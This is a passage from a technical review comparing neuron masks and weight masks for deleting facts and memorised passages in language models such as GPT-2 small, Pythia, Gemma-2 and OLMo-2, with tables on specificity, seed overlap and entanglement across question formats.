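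The theorem shows that suitable masks exist in very wide random networks, and the same paper shows that finding the best one is computationally hard in general. The proof supports the idea that weight masks can create behaviour that neuron masks cannot, but we can't use it to estimate how much of this happened in GPT-2, which has a fixed width and trained weights.

### Evidence on the two explanations

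The weight masks also preserved the held-out control facts, so they did more than memorise the training facts. However, the held-out facts have the same relation as the training facts and similar wording, so a flexible mask could have learned to protect that kind of sentence in general.

The neuron masks' suppression carried over better to new wordings, which gives some support to the idea that the weight masks fitted their training sentences. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on three WordNet sets. On the original wordings, the two kinds of mask raised target perplexity by similar amounts, averaging 396 for neuron masks and 379 for weight masks. On 20 new wordings, the neuron masks raised it by 867, 942 and 1,929, or about 1,250 on average, compared with about 700 for the weight masks.

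The neuron masks also changed control perplexity in the new wordings by −325, +285 and +655. On average, this was an increase of about 9% from a starting perplexity of 2,368, compared with roughly 39% on the targets. The stronger effect on new wordings doesn't prove that neuron masks fit the training sentences less closely, because they removed about four times as many weights as the weight masks, and a larger deletion could have done more damage in every wording.

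Bayazit and colleagues also removed only the neurons that all three searches for a set of target facts had selected, which account for 2.7% of the maskable weights. This raised perplexity by 63.9 on the target facts, 3.5 on the control facts and 2.4 on text. They note that this smaller mask protects the control facts much better than the original masks do, but suppresses the targets less. The target rise is about 18 times the control rise for both the shared neurons and the original masks, so by this measure the shared neurons are no more selective. On a logarithmic scale they look somewhat more selective, so the result is weak evidence that some neurons are more specific to the targets than others.

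The weight masks never removed a complete row or column of a matrix, so they did not work by switching off whole neurons. Bayazit and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that interventions have to act on neurons. But we would expect this result under either explanation. If neurons are shared between facts, a good weight mask will leave part of each neuron in place. A mask that is merely flexible will also pick scattered weights, and the sparsity loss discourages it from removing a whole column when a few weights are enough.

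The test of different loss weights comes closest to comparing the two kinds of mask at equal sparsity. When the loss emphasized ordinary text, the neuron mask removed 3.3% of the weights and the mask on individual weights removed 3.1%.

| Emphasis | Unit | Weights removed | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Weights | 3.1% | +17.3 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
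| | Neurons | 3.3% | +297.5 | +3.9 | +2.9 |
| Control facts | Weights | 2.7% | +80.9 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| | Neurons | 4.7% | +110.2 | +11.8 | +3.5 |
| Suppression | Weights | 1.5% | +12,516.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| | Neurons | 6.7% | +255.1 | +44.7 | +5.2 |

In that setting, the neuron masks suppressed the targets far more than the weight masks did and raised control perplexity by only 3.9. The damage to control facts in the main experiment therefore depends partly on the balance of the losses and on how much the mask removes, and is not an unavoidable result of masking neurons. However, this test used only two sets of facts and one seed, and the best weight masks in the table are still far better than the best neuron masks.

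No neuron checkpoint met the selection criteria in any of these three settings. These were presumably the strictest criteria, which allow perplexity on text to rise by only 1, because the masks trained with the emphasis on text would have met looser criteria. In the main experiment, the average neuron mask exceeded even the loosest limit on control facts in eight of the ten sets.

### A fairer comparison

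A fair test would train both kinds of mask to remove the same share of the weights, at several levels from about 1% to 5%. It would then compare the damage to control facts when both masks suppress the target facts equally. If neuron masks still did more damage, the number of weights removed could not explain the difference. If the difference disappeared, much of the original result would be due to neuron masks removing three to six times as many weights.

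Even at equal sparsity, a weight mask has far more choices than a neuron mask. Researchers could reduce this difference by dividing each neuron's weights into two, four or eight groups, with one mask value per group. They could also compare different ways of forming the same number of groups. If only the number of choices matters, random groups should work about as well as groups that follow attention heads or other model structure. If some groupings allow much cleaner deletions than others, the model's organisation matters too.

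Running both searches on invented subjects, such as the "blicket", would test more directly whether weight masks do better because they have more freedom to fit. The model has no stored knowledge about these subjects. If weight masks could still flatten the predictions about them without affecting the control facts, and neuron masks could not, the advantage of weight masks would not depend on stored knowledge.

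### Memorised passages in larger models

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared deleting neurons with deleting individual weights, using passages that a model can continue word for word. It tested several methods of choosing what to delete in two open Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Hard Concrete learns a mask over neurons, while Activations chooses neurons by how active they are. Subnet and BalancedSubnet learn masks over weights, and only BalancedSubnet has a loss term that preserves performance on other text.

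| Method | Unit | 2.8B: passages reproduced | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: passages reproduced | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard Concrete | Neurons | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Activations | Neurons | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Subnet | Weights | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

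In the smaller model, all four methods removed most of the memorised passages. Subnet harmed performance on other text about as much as the neuron methods did, and BalancedSubnet harmed it much less. Masking individual weights was therefore not enough to make the deletion specific, and most of the improvement came from the protective loss. Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that weight-based methods work better, but their best one differs from the neuron methods in its loss as well as in what it masks.

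The GPT-2 experiments do not have this problem, because both kinds of mask used the same protective losses. Together, the two papers suggest that protective losses are more effective when the mask can choose individual weights. The evidence is indirect, since repeating a passage word for word may depend on different mechanisms than recalling a fact. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) also reports that pruning neurons or weights in small test models can suppress memorised text but substantially lowers accuracy, especially on mathematical sequences.

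### Skills that share neurons

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether they could keep one skill in a network and delete another. They trained small networks on artificial tasks. Some input bits select the task, and the network has to decide whether certain other bits contain an odd number of ones. They then removed the neurons that mattered least for one task and retrained the network briefly on that task. Even when they had pruned as much as that task allowed, they could often recover some performance on the task they were trying to delete.

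This is direct evidence that two skills can share neurons, but the amount of sharing varied with the random seed, and in some networks pruning separated the skills completely. When Michaud and colleagues first trained the network with a penalty that pushes all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero, they could prune more neurons and could no longer recover the unwanted task.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise it in predicting Python code. After a moderate amount of further training, it made no difference whether they had removed the neurons with the lowest estimated importance or random ones. This is consistent with many neurons contributing to Python code, but the further training could also have repaired initial differences. Writing Python is also a much broader ability than recalling a dozen facts. They note that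 their pruning method is simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly. They did not compare neurons with individual weights.

### Features as units for facts

The features of a sparse autoencoder are another kind of unit. Each is a direction that can involve many neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares these features with neurons in Google's Gemma-2 models. Removing the most active features after the MLP lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as removing neurons. Removing a single feature lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing a single neuron.

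To remove a feature, they set it to zero, rebuilt the model's activation from the remaining features, and inserted the result into the model. The rebuilt activation is never exact, so some of the drop may come from reconstruction error. A feature with a stronger effect is also not necessarily specific to one fact.

Their second experiment, which permanently deleted weights, is closer to the GPT-2 comparison. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts and then tried to erase those facts. The neuron method set whole columns of the second MLP matrices to zero, while the feature method used the autoencoder to choose individual weights in those matrices.

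| Share of questions, approximate | Feature method | Neuron method |
|---|---|---|
| Erased facts the model no longer answers | 80% | 65% |
| The same facts in other wordings | 70% | 25% |
| Unrelated facts the model still answers | 70% | 20% |

The feature method was better in every respect, and the difference between the methods on unrelated facts resembles the result for GPT-2 small. But the two methods also choose what to delete differently, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the smaller unit. It is also unclear why the feature method deletes particular weights within a column. The published formula appears to use the feature's number as the row number, although there are many more features than rows. Chen and colleagues describe their way of translating features into weights as suboptimal.

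### Hidden neurons and vector coordinates

Neurons may also be better units than these results suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used the activations of hidden MLP neurons instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output. With a better method of scoring the neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, and fixing them at their average values removed the choice almost completely. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

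Hidden neurons may work better than the coordinates of the output vector because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This would favor features that align with individual neurons. The MLP applies no such function to the output coordinates, so a feature can just as easily lie in a direction that combines many of them.

This distinction matters for GPT-2, where a "neuron" in the mask can be any input of a linear layer. Of the 32,256 neurons, 18,432 are hidden MLP neurons. The other 13,824 are coordinates of vectors entering the attention matrices or the first MLP matrix, and two thirds of the maskable weights act on them. The neuron masks may therefore have damaged control facts partly because so many of their units were coordinates. Training a mask over hidden MLP neurons alone would test this.

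Arora and colleagues give good evidence that the choice of neuron matters, but their main tests concern grammar in sentences built from four templates. They did not check whether removing the 200 neurons would harm other abilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about specificity. Neuron masks have since worked for factual knowledge in larger models, which is another reason not to treat the result for GPT-2 small as a general limit.

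### The same neurons for unrelated facts

A neuron can matter for many facts without storing any of them. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) used the attribution method of Dai and colleagues to select the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, although the answers included words as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". If the selected neurons stored individual facts, the lists should have differed much more from prompt to prompt.

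Balogh then set each prompt's 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, and it rose for 17 of the 20 prompts. He concludes that these neurons adjust predictions in general, often towards common words such as "the", and that attention supplies most of the factual information.

The recurrence of the same neurons is the stronger result. The rise in probability is harder to interpret, because switching off a neuron with a high positive attribution score should lower the probability. The ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, or the neurons may have a different effect when they are all set to zero together. The test also covered only one layer and 20 prompts, and it used a fixed number of neurons per prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that recurred across several wordings of a fact.

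If general-purpose neurons are common, they could also explain the damage to control facts. A neuron that helps produce the right kind of answer would affect many facts even if it had only one function. Deleting it would harm target and control facts together, as would deleting a neuron in superposition, and the GPT-2 masking experiments cannot distinguish the two cases. The neurons that Balogh found are unlikely to be responsible, however. Removing them usually made the correct answer more probable, so a search for neurons whose removal suppresses a fact would tend to leave them in place.

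## Whether repeated searches find the same weights

If a set of facts depends on particular weights, searches with different random seeds should select mostly the same ones. Bayazit and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with the communication, location and representation facts from WordNet. They measured the overlap between three masks as the number of units that all three select divided by the number that at least one selects.

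| Masks compared | Unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, three seeds | Weights | 3.7% on average (3.5% to 3.8%) |
| Three sets of facts, same seed | Weights | 3.6% on average (2.7% to 4.1%) |
| Same facts, three seeds | Neurons | 34% to 44% |

Every weight starts with the same selection probability, so the seed affects only the random draws during the search and presumably the order of the control facts and text. These differences are enough to make the search select almost entirely different weights. Csordás and colleagues had already found large differences between seeds in smaller networks.

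The weight masks do target the same general area. They all remove an unusually large share of the weights in the same three attention heads in layers 7 and 12. Among the query, key and value matrices, they consistently remove the most from the value matrices.

### The overlap expected by chance

An overlap of 3.7% is small, but it is far more than chance would produce if every weight were equally likely to be selected. The masks for these three sets remove an average of 1.2% of the maskable weights. If three masks each select a share $p$ of the weights independently, all three select a given weight with probability $p^3$, and at least one selects it with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. The expected overlap is therefore about

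$$\frac{p^3}{1-(1-p)^3} = \frac{0.012^3}{1-0.988^3} \approx 0.005\%.$$

By chance, the three masks would have only about 73 of the 42.5 million weights in common. The measured overlap corresponds to roughly 49,000.

This baseline is too low because the masks select a larger share of the weights in some modules than in others. Suppose each mask selects 6.6% of the weights in one tenth of the model and 0.6% in the rest. The average is still 1.2%, but the expected overlap rises to about 0.08%, because most chance overlaps occur in the tenth where the masks select more weights.

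Differences between layers probably cannot explain all of the overlap. In the final layer's attention matrices, masks for the same facts overlap by about 10%. These matrices contain 2.4 million weights, and a typical mask selects about 510,000 weights across the whole model. Even if all 510,000 were chosen at random from these matrices, the overlap would be about 2%.

Differences between heads could explain more of the overlap, since a single head has only about 200,000 weights. Weight size may matter too, if every search favours large weights. A better baseline would be the overlap that remains after shuffling each learned mask among weights of similar size in the same head or matrix.

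### Same facts and different facts

Masks for different facts overlap little, as localisation predicts, since different facts should depend on different weights. But masks for the same facts overlap no more than that. In the attention matrices of the final layer, the overlap is slightly higher for different facts (12%) than for the same facts (10%). These figures give no sign that the target facts influence which weights the searches select.

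The searches also share the model, the control facts, the ordinary text and the pressure towards small masks. Even without the suppression loss, the search selected some weights whose deletion improved predictions on the control facts. Other searches may select some of these weights for the same reason, whatever their target facts.

The comparison slightly favours the masks for different facts because they share a seed, which could push their searches towards the same weights if it produces the same random draws. Three sets of facts and three seeds give nine masks, or 36 pairs. Nine pairs share the facts, nine share the seed, and 18 share neither. Comparing the nine pairs that share the facts with the 18 that share neither would show whether the facts affect the choice of weights at all.

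Masks for different facts can have different effects even when their overlap figures are similar. In the CommonsenseQA test, one of the two masks clearly lowered accuracy more on its own half of the questions. But that mask's specificity does not have to come from weights that another search would find again.

### Deleting the shared weights or all of them

Bayazit and colleagues also combined the masks from the three seeds and deleted the weights that the combined mask selected. The table shows the resulting change in perplexity, averaged over the three sets of facts.

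| Weights deleted | Share of maskable weights | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask, on average | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Selected by any of the three | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| Selected by at least two | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Selected by all three | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

Deleting the weights found by all three searches has almost no effect on the target facts, raising perplexity by about 5%. Perplexity on the control facts rises by about the same amount, so the damage is not specific to the target facts. If the shared weights were the true location of the facts and the rest of each mask were accidental, deleting those weights alone should have caused most of the suppression.

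The shared weights matter for ordinary text. They make up only 0.1% of the weights, but deleting them raises text perplexity by 2.1, about as much as deleting 1.4% at random. Deleting a complete mask, which includes the shared weights, raises it by only 0.4, so the other deletions in each mask must offset most of the damage. This fits the earlier finding that restoring a few randomly chosen deleted weights at first made the model's predictions on text worse.

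By a rough calculation from the shares in the table, a second search has about a 20% chance of selecting a weight that the first selected, and a third has nearly a 50% chance of selecting a weight that both of the others selected. So the searches tend to select the same small group of weights, and this group seems to have a strong influence on the model in general.

Deleting every weight that any of the searches selected suppresses the targets much more strongly but no longer protects other facts. Bayazit and colleagues note that the harm to control facts and text is about what a random mask of the same size would cause. The earlier figures support this, since random masks that removed 1.2% of the weights raised control perplexity by 17.0 for these three sets, which scales to about 44 at 3.1%. Each search seems to find deletions whose side effects cancel out, but they no longer cancel when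 the masks are merged. The researchers suggest starting a further search from the merged mask, which might make the side effects cancel again while keeping the stronger suppression.

Bayazit and colleagues also merged masks for different facts with the same seed, and they report results identical to those above in every decimal place. Merging different masks should not give identical results, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. In either case, the weights that the masks share do not account for the suppression.

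### Why neuron masks agree more

Neuron masks for these facts remove about 4.8% of the weights. Three random selections of that share of the neurons would overlap by about 0.08%, so the measured overlap of 34% to 44% is also far above chance. Deleting the shared neurons raised target perplexity about a sixth as much as deleting a complete neuron mask, while deleting the shared weights raised it only about a fiftieth as much as deleting a complete weight mask.

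One likely reason is that far fewer neuron masks than weight masks satisfy the losses. If two weights in the same column have similar effects, one weight search may delete the first and another the second. A neuron mask must delete both or keep both, so neuron searches can't differ in this way.

Agreement between seeds does not show that the neurons are specific to the facts. Bayazit and colleagues do not report how much the neuron masks for different facts overlap, so the shared neurons could be ones that matter for all sentences of this form. This is a real possibility, because Balogh found some of the same neurons in most of his lists, whatever the fact.

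Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, found the same contrast in a model that answers questions about images. They trained masks to improve the model's performance on new tasks, not to remove facts. The masks keep or weaken connections, using values anywhere between 0 and 1. For a model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained masks over individual weights and masks over attention heads and MLP neurons, with five seeds each.

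The weight masks reached similar sparsity and performance with every seed, but the positions of the weakened weights changed. The masks over larger units were more consistent. In every run, they strongly suppressed the same attention head in the first layer and suppressed about 400 MLP neurons, mostly in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues describe these patterns as reproducible but do not report how much the sets of neurons overlapped, so we can't compare their result directly with the 34% to 44% overlap in GPT-2.

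This makes it unlikely that the instability in GPT-2 is specific to factual knowledge. A search over millions of individual weights seems to have many solutions of about the same quality, even when the goal is to improve the model. The more flexible masks also performed better. On TextVQA, a test that requires reading text in images, the weight masks scored 49.6 and the masks over larger units 43.7, although Zhang and colleagues had tuned the settings only for the weight masks.

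### Degenerate knowledge neurons

Repeated searches might also find different weights because the model stores the same fact more than once. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for such duplicate storage among knowledge neurons, which they located with a variant of integrated gradients. They call a group of neurons degenerate if suppressing part of the group barely lowers the probability of the correct answer but suppressing the whole group lowers it a lot. The term comes from biology, where it describes different structures that can perform the same function.

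Chen and colleagues tested only pairs of neurons, because each additional neuron doubles the number of possible groups and checking them all would take too long. They found degenerate pairs in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual models, so the duplication does not arise only from learning the same fact in several languages. They distinguish these neurons from redundant ones, which could be deleted without loss. Each neuron in a degenerate pair may also help store other facts, so deleting it could damage those.

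In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended the definition to groups of any size. They clustered knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them and kept the clusters that could each produce the answer alone. For facts with two such clusters in GPT-2, suppressing one lowered the probability of the correct answer by 7.9% on average, and suppressing both lowered it by 53%. If the two effects had been independent, suppressing both would have lowered it by only about 15%. Across facts with different numbers of clusters, the average drop was 9.3% when at least one cluster remained active and 55.6% when all were suppressed.

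This is the pattern backup copies would produce, but the selection of clusters partly guarantees it. A cluster counted only if it could express the fact alone, so the model was bound to do fairly well as long as one remained. Other clustering methods gave a much weaker contrast. With k-means, a standard method, the two figures were 34.4% and 38.9%. The pairs from the 2023 method did not show the pattern in this test, since suppressing all of them lowered the probability by just 0.9%. Chen and colleagues therefore give evidence that some neurons in GPT-2 can stand in for each other, but not that the model stores most facts this way. Even with every cluster suppressed, almost half of the original probability remained on average.

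### Explanations for the low overlap

Backup copies alone cannot explain the low overlap. If a model stores a fact in two places and either is enough, a mask has to damage both copies to suppress the fact. If there were only one way to do that, any two successful masks would be nearly identical. But the GPT-2 masks are almost entirely different, and each one suppresses the facts on its own.

Another form of redundancy fits better: many weights may each add a little to the correct word's score, so that deleting any large enough group of them lowers the word's probability. If 1,000 weights contributed equally and each search deleted 300 of them at random, three masks would overlap by about 4%. The GPT-2 masks only reduced the correct word's probability to about a third, so no search had to find every contributing weight.

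Alternatively, the fact may depend on one mechanism that a search can break at many points. If a signal passes through two weights in turn, setting either one to zero blocks it, so two searches can both succeed without selecting any of the same weights. The mechanism could serve many facts, as long as the search can repair the damage to the control facts by deleting other weights. In some unlearning experiments, a random region works as well as the true one, which also suggests that a fact can be disrupted in many ways.

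The third possibility is noise in the optimiser. A mask may contain a few weights whose deletion suppresses the facts and many whose deletion does little. The sparsity loss should return the unnecessary weights to the model, but it averages over 42 million weights, so its gradient on each is tiny and random variation in the other gradients could outweigh it. The simplest version of this explanation predicts that all searches share the useful weights. Deleting the shared weights has only a small effect, which contradicts that version, but noise could still account for part of each mask.

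Three experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first deletes the weights in two masks for the same facts together and compares the effect with that of deleting each mask's weights alone. The second restores part of a mask, such as all its weights in one layer. The third trims each mask by restoring every weight that makes no difference to the suppression or the side effects, then measures the overlap again.

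| Explanation | Deleting two masks together | Returning part of a mask | Overlap after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup copies | Little more than one mask | Restores the fact if the part contains a whole copy | Depends on how many ways there are to damage each copy |
| Many small contributions | Effects add up | Restores the fact gradually | Stays low |
| One mechanism with many breaking points | Little more than one mask | Does nothing if another break remains | Stays low |
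| Noise in the optimiser | Depends on the useful weights | Usually does nothing | Rises sharply |

The merged masks already provide a rough version of the first experiment. A single mask multiplied target perplexity by about 3.3, and the merged mask multiplied it by about 13. If the three masks' effects had multiplied together, the merged factor would have been about 35. If one mask had already broken the only mechanism, the factor would have stayed near 3.3. Some of the merged mask's effect is general damage, since control perplexity also rose by about 60%, and the figures are averages over three sets of facts. The result therefore fits a mixture of separate contributions and shared mechanisms better than either alone.

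All of these comparisons use one sentence format for each fact. In larger models, the mask for a fact can also depend on the task used to train the mask, and repeating the search with new seeds would not reveal this.

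## Neuron and attention-head masks in larger models

Neuron masks damaged the control facts in GPT-2 small, but they have since isolated single facts in much larger models. Elhelo and colleagues adapted Bayazit and colleagues' method to four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and trained a separate mask for each fact in each question format. Deleting the selected neurons and attention heads often made the model fail on that fact in that format. The model could usually still give the same fact in other formats and answer other questions in the same format.

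They conclude that models store a fact separately for different kinds of question. Their deletions are good evidence that neuron masks can be specific to one fact, but weaker evidence for separate storage.

### Training a mask for one fact in one format

The models were OLMo-2 (7B and 13B) and Google's Gemma-2 (9B and 27B). The facts covered five relations, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. In the generation formats, the model produces the answer itself by answering an open question, filling in a blank in a sentence, or answering a two-step question, such as one asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. In the discrimination formats, it picks the right answer from four options, picks the wrong answer from two, or judges whether a statement is true.

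Elhelo and colleagues kept only facts on which the model already scored well in every format, at least 0.75 for generation and 0.85 for discrimination. They trained masks for 437 facts across the three smaller models.

The mask can select any attention head or hidden MLP neuron. Unlike the search for GPT-2, this search adds no random noise. Training takes 2,500 steps and minimises the sum of four losses, three of which use the probability $p$ of the correct answer's first token.

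The necessity loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = (p_{\text{deleted}} - \tau)^2,$$

where $p_{\text{deleted}}$ is the probability after the deletion and $\tau$ is the level of guessing: 0 for generation, 0.25 for four choices and 0.5 for two. In the discrimination formats, a second term pushes the total probability of the wrong answers towards $1-\tau$. This encourages the search to change the model's answer rather than its ability to answer in the required form.

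The sufficiency loss turns the placeholder test into a training goal. The program inserts the selected parts' activations from the original question into a run where "xx" replaces "France", and the loss compares the resulting probability with the intact model's probability on the original question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = (p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{intact}})^2$$

The specificity loss penalises changes to other facts $f'$ in the target format $t$, and to the target fact $f$ in other formats $t'$:

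$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = \underset{f' \neq f}{\text{mean}}\,\big(p_{\text{deleted}}(f',t)-p_{\text{intact}}(f',t)\big)^2 + \sum_{t' \neq t}\big(p_{\text{deleted}}(f,t')-p_{\text{intact}}(f,t')\big)^2$$

A matching term discourages masks whose saved activations also restore answers to these other questions. The sparsity loss, which has a weight of 10, is the share of neurons selected plus the share of heads selected. The models have about a hundred times as many neurons as heads, so a single average over both would penalize selecting a whole head no more than selecting one neuron.

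For each format, Elhelo and colleagues wrote ten wordings, discarded the three on which the model did worst, trained the mask on five and tested it on the other two. They tested specificity on a held-out quarter of the other facts. They measured accuracy by checking whether the model's top token matched the answer, ignoring harmless differences such as capitalization.

### Accuracy after deletion and patching

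The table shows the range across formats for two of the models. The changes in accuracy are relative, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as a 50% drop.

| | OLMo-2-7B, official languages | Gemma-2-27B, capitals and official languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy on the target fact and format | 29% to 89% | 10% to 93% |
| Change for other formats and other facts | at most 8% | at most 2% |
| Lost accuracy that patching restores | 69% to 102% | 49% to 100% |

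The 13B and 9B models gave similar results. Accuracy usually fell least when the model had to pick the wrong answer from two, where guessing is right half the time. In the 27B model, patching restored little accuracy on other questions, except that activations from a mask for fill-in-the-blank sentences restored 45% of the accuracy on open questions about official languages.

Elhelo and colleagues did not delete random masks of the same size, and used a random baseline only for the overlap between masks. The masks for other facts partly serve as a control, because they come from the same search and deleting them barely affected recall of held-out facts in the same format. Deleting another question's experts served as a similar control in mixture-of-experts models.

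Comparing selected neurons with random ones is not enough to show that the selected neurons store facts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on questions about capitals with two possible answers. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all these questions, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

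The masks of Elhelo and colleagues pass two tests that neurons carrying a constant signal would fail. Deleting such neurons should damage other facts in the same format. Patching their activations into a prompt without the subject should not restore the fact, because the activations would be about the same with or without the subject.

However, patching does not show that the selected parts store the fact. A neuron in the last layer that raises the score of "Paris" could restore the answer even if the model had retrieved it much earlier. Such a neuron might look specific to generation formats, since the correct token in a discrimination format is a choice number or "True". But such a neuron would not explain why masks for open questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences have separate effects, because the answer to both is "Paris".

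### Entanglement scores

To compare formats, Elhelo and colleagues calculated how cleanly each mask separates its target from everything else:

$$\text{Ent} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1-\Delta_{\text{target}}) + \Delta_{\text{other facts}} + \Delta_{\text{other formats}}\big]$$

$\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the relative fall in accuracy on the target, and the other two terms are the average changes for other facts and other formats. All three are corrected for guessing. A score of 0 means the deletion destroys the target and changes nothing else.

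The score averaged 0.21 for discrimination formats and 0.11 for generation formats across three models and five relations. True-or-false statements scored highest, at 0.25, and two-step questions lowest, at 0.09.

A mask that selects nothing scores 0.33, so the average of 0.32 for picking the wrong musical instrument in Gemma-2-9B is barely better than an empty mask's score. A high score can also mean that the search failed to suppress the target, even if it did little damage elsewhere. If a mask had no side effects, a score of 0.21 would mean that the target's accuracy above guessing fell by 37%, and a score of 0.11 would mean that it fell by 67%.

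In a further test on OLMo-2-7B, each mask had to protect only one other format. Masks for discrimination formats again scored worse, averaging 0.11 to 0.25, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for generation formats.

Formats also differed in the training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B, where nearly half of the tested facts failed to carry over to another format that the model had already learned. Facts that it first learned in a generation format carried over more often. But a format counted as learned as soon as the model could answer a quarter of the facts in it. A fact that the model already knew in another format then counted as a failure if the model couldn't answer it in the new format at that same snapshot, when it might still be failing on most facts. Many of the failures may therefore reflect how gradually the model learned a format rather than where it stored the facts.

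### Answering with a chain of thought

Elhelo and colleagues then asked the damaged models to reason step by step before answering. When Gemma-2-9B directly answered questions about which country a landmark is in, deleting the parts selected for a format lowered accuracy in that format by 20% to 72%. When it could first reason for up to 200 tokens, accuracy fell by 12% to 30%. The other models and relations showed a similar pattern.

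The model can therefore often still produce the fact after the deletion. When it reasons before answering, it can generate the fact in a sentence unlike the test question and then copy the answer. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that reasoning uses parts of the model that serve other formats. If so, deleting those parts should hurt reasoning more than direct answers. For each fact, they chose the mask from another format that did the most damage. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning.

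This second result is harder to interpret because a long answer gives any deletion more chances to cause a mistake, and choosing the most harmful of several masks exaggerates the effect of such mistakes. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the fall is unrelated to the format.

### Why neuron masks isolated single facts here

Part of the difference from GPT-2 small arises because the later study measures accuracy rather than perplexity. The neuron masks in GPT-2 small raised perplexity on the WordNet control facts by 30%. If a similar change lowered the probability of a well-known answer from 0.90 to 0.69, the model would still give that answer and its accuracy would not change. The later study's accuracy scores would therefore not reflect some of the damage that counted against the GPT-2 masks.

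The choice of facts probably matters too. Each mask in the larger models has to suppress only one fact, which the model knows well, whereas the GPT-2 masks had to suppress whole sets of facts, many of which the model barely knew. When the model knows a fact well, the search has a clear signal to disrupt, and disrupting one fact should require fewer deletions than disrupting dozens.

The new losses cover more cases than the GPT-2 losses but are less strict in some respects. They consider only the answer tokens, whereas the GPT-2 losses covered the model's whole prediction. If deletion lowers the correct answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 in a generation format, the necessity loss falls from 0.81 to 0.01. This leaves little pressure to lower the probability further, although 0.1 is far above random guessing.

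The masks also select different units. Elhelo and colleagues mask whole attention heads and hidden MLP neurons, whereas many of the "neurons" in the GPT-2 masks were coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers. Arora and colleagues found an advantage for hidden neurons in both Llama and Gemma-2-9B. Unlike the GPT-2 masks, the later masks could also select units in the lower half of the model.

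The average entanglement scores of the three smaller models were 0.16 for OLMo-2-7B, 0.17 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.18 for Gemma-2-9B. These scores don't support the idea that wider models, which have more neurons, have less need to share them between facts. The side effects were smaller in the 27B model, but for that model Elhelo and colleagues gave the sparsity loss ten times its usual weight, which favours smaller masks, and tested only two relations, with 21 facts each.

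The measure and the choice of facts are therefore the most plausible explanations, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. Researchers could run the new search on facts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They could also report perplexity on the control facts for the OLMo-2 masks, to show directly how much damage accuracy doesn't capture.

### Whether separate masks mean separate storage

In the main experiment, the masks for the same fact in different formats cannot overlap, because each search excludes the units that earlier searches selected. Elhelo and colleagues repeated the experiment without this rule and got similar results. The masks still overlapped by only 5% on average for neurons and 0.6% for attention heads. In Gemma-2-9B, they contained no attention heads.

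However, small masks chosen at random would hardly overlap. Random sets of neurons from the same layers had an overlap of 0.4%, as expected if each set contained about 0.8% of the neurons. An overlap of 5% means that two masks of equal size share about a tenth of their neurons, so the masks for different formats share far more than expected by chance.

To attribute the low overlap to the format, we would need to know how much two masks for the same fact in the same format overlap. In GPT-2 small, masks from repeated neuron searches overlapped by 34% to 44%, but those from repeated weight searches by only about 4%. If masks from repeated searches in the larger models also overlapped by about 5%, changing the format would have made no difference. Elhelo and colleagues leave to future work a related test that repeats the search in the same format but excludes the units already found. Their main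 experiment took about five GPU hours per fact for all formats, or roughly an hour per mask, so either test would be feasible on a few dozen facts.

The specificity loss also reduces the overlap. If a neuron matters for a fact in two formats, deleting it harms the format the mask is supposed to protect, so both searches tend to avoid deleting it. The masks therefore overlap less than the parts the model uses in the two formats.

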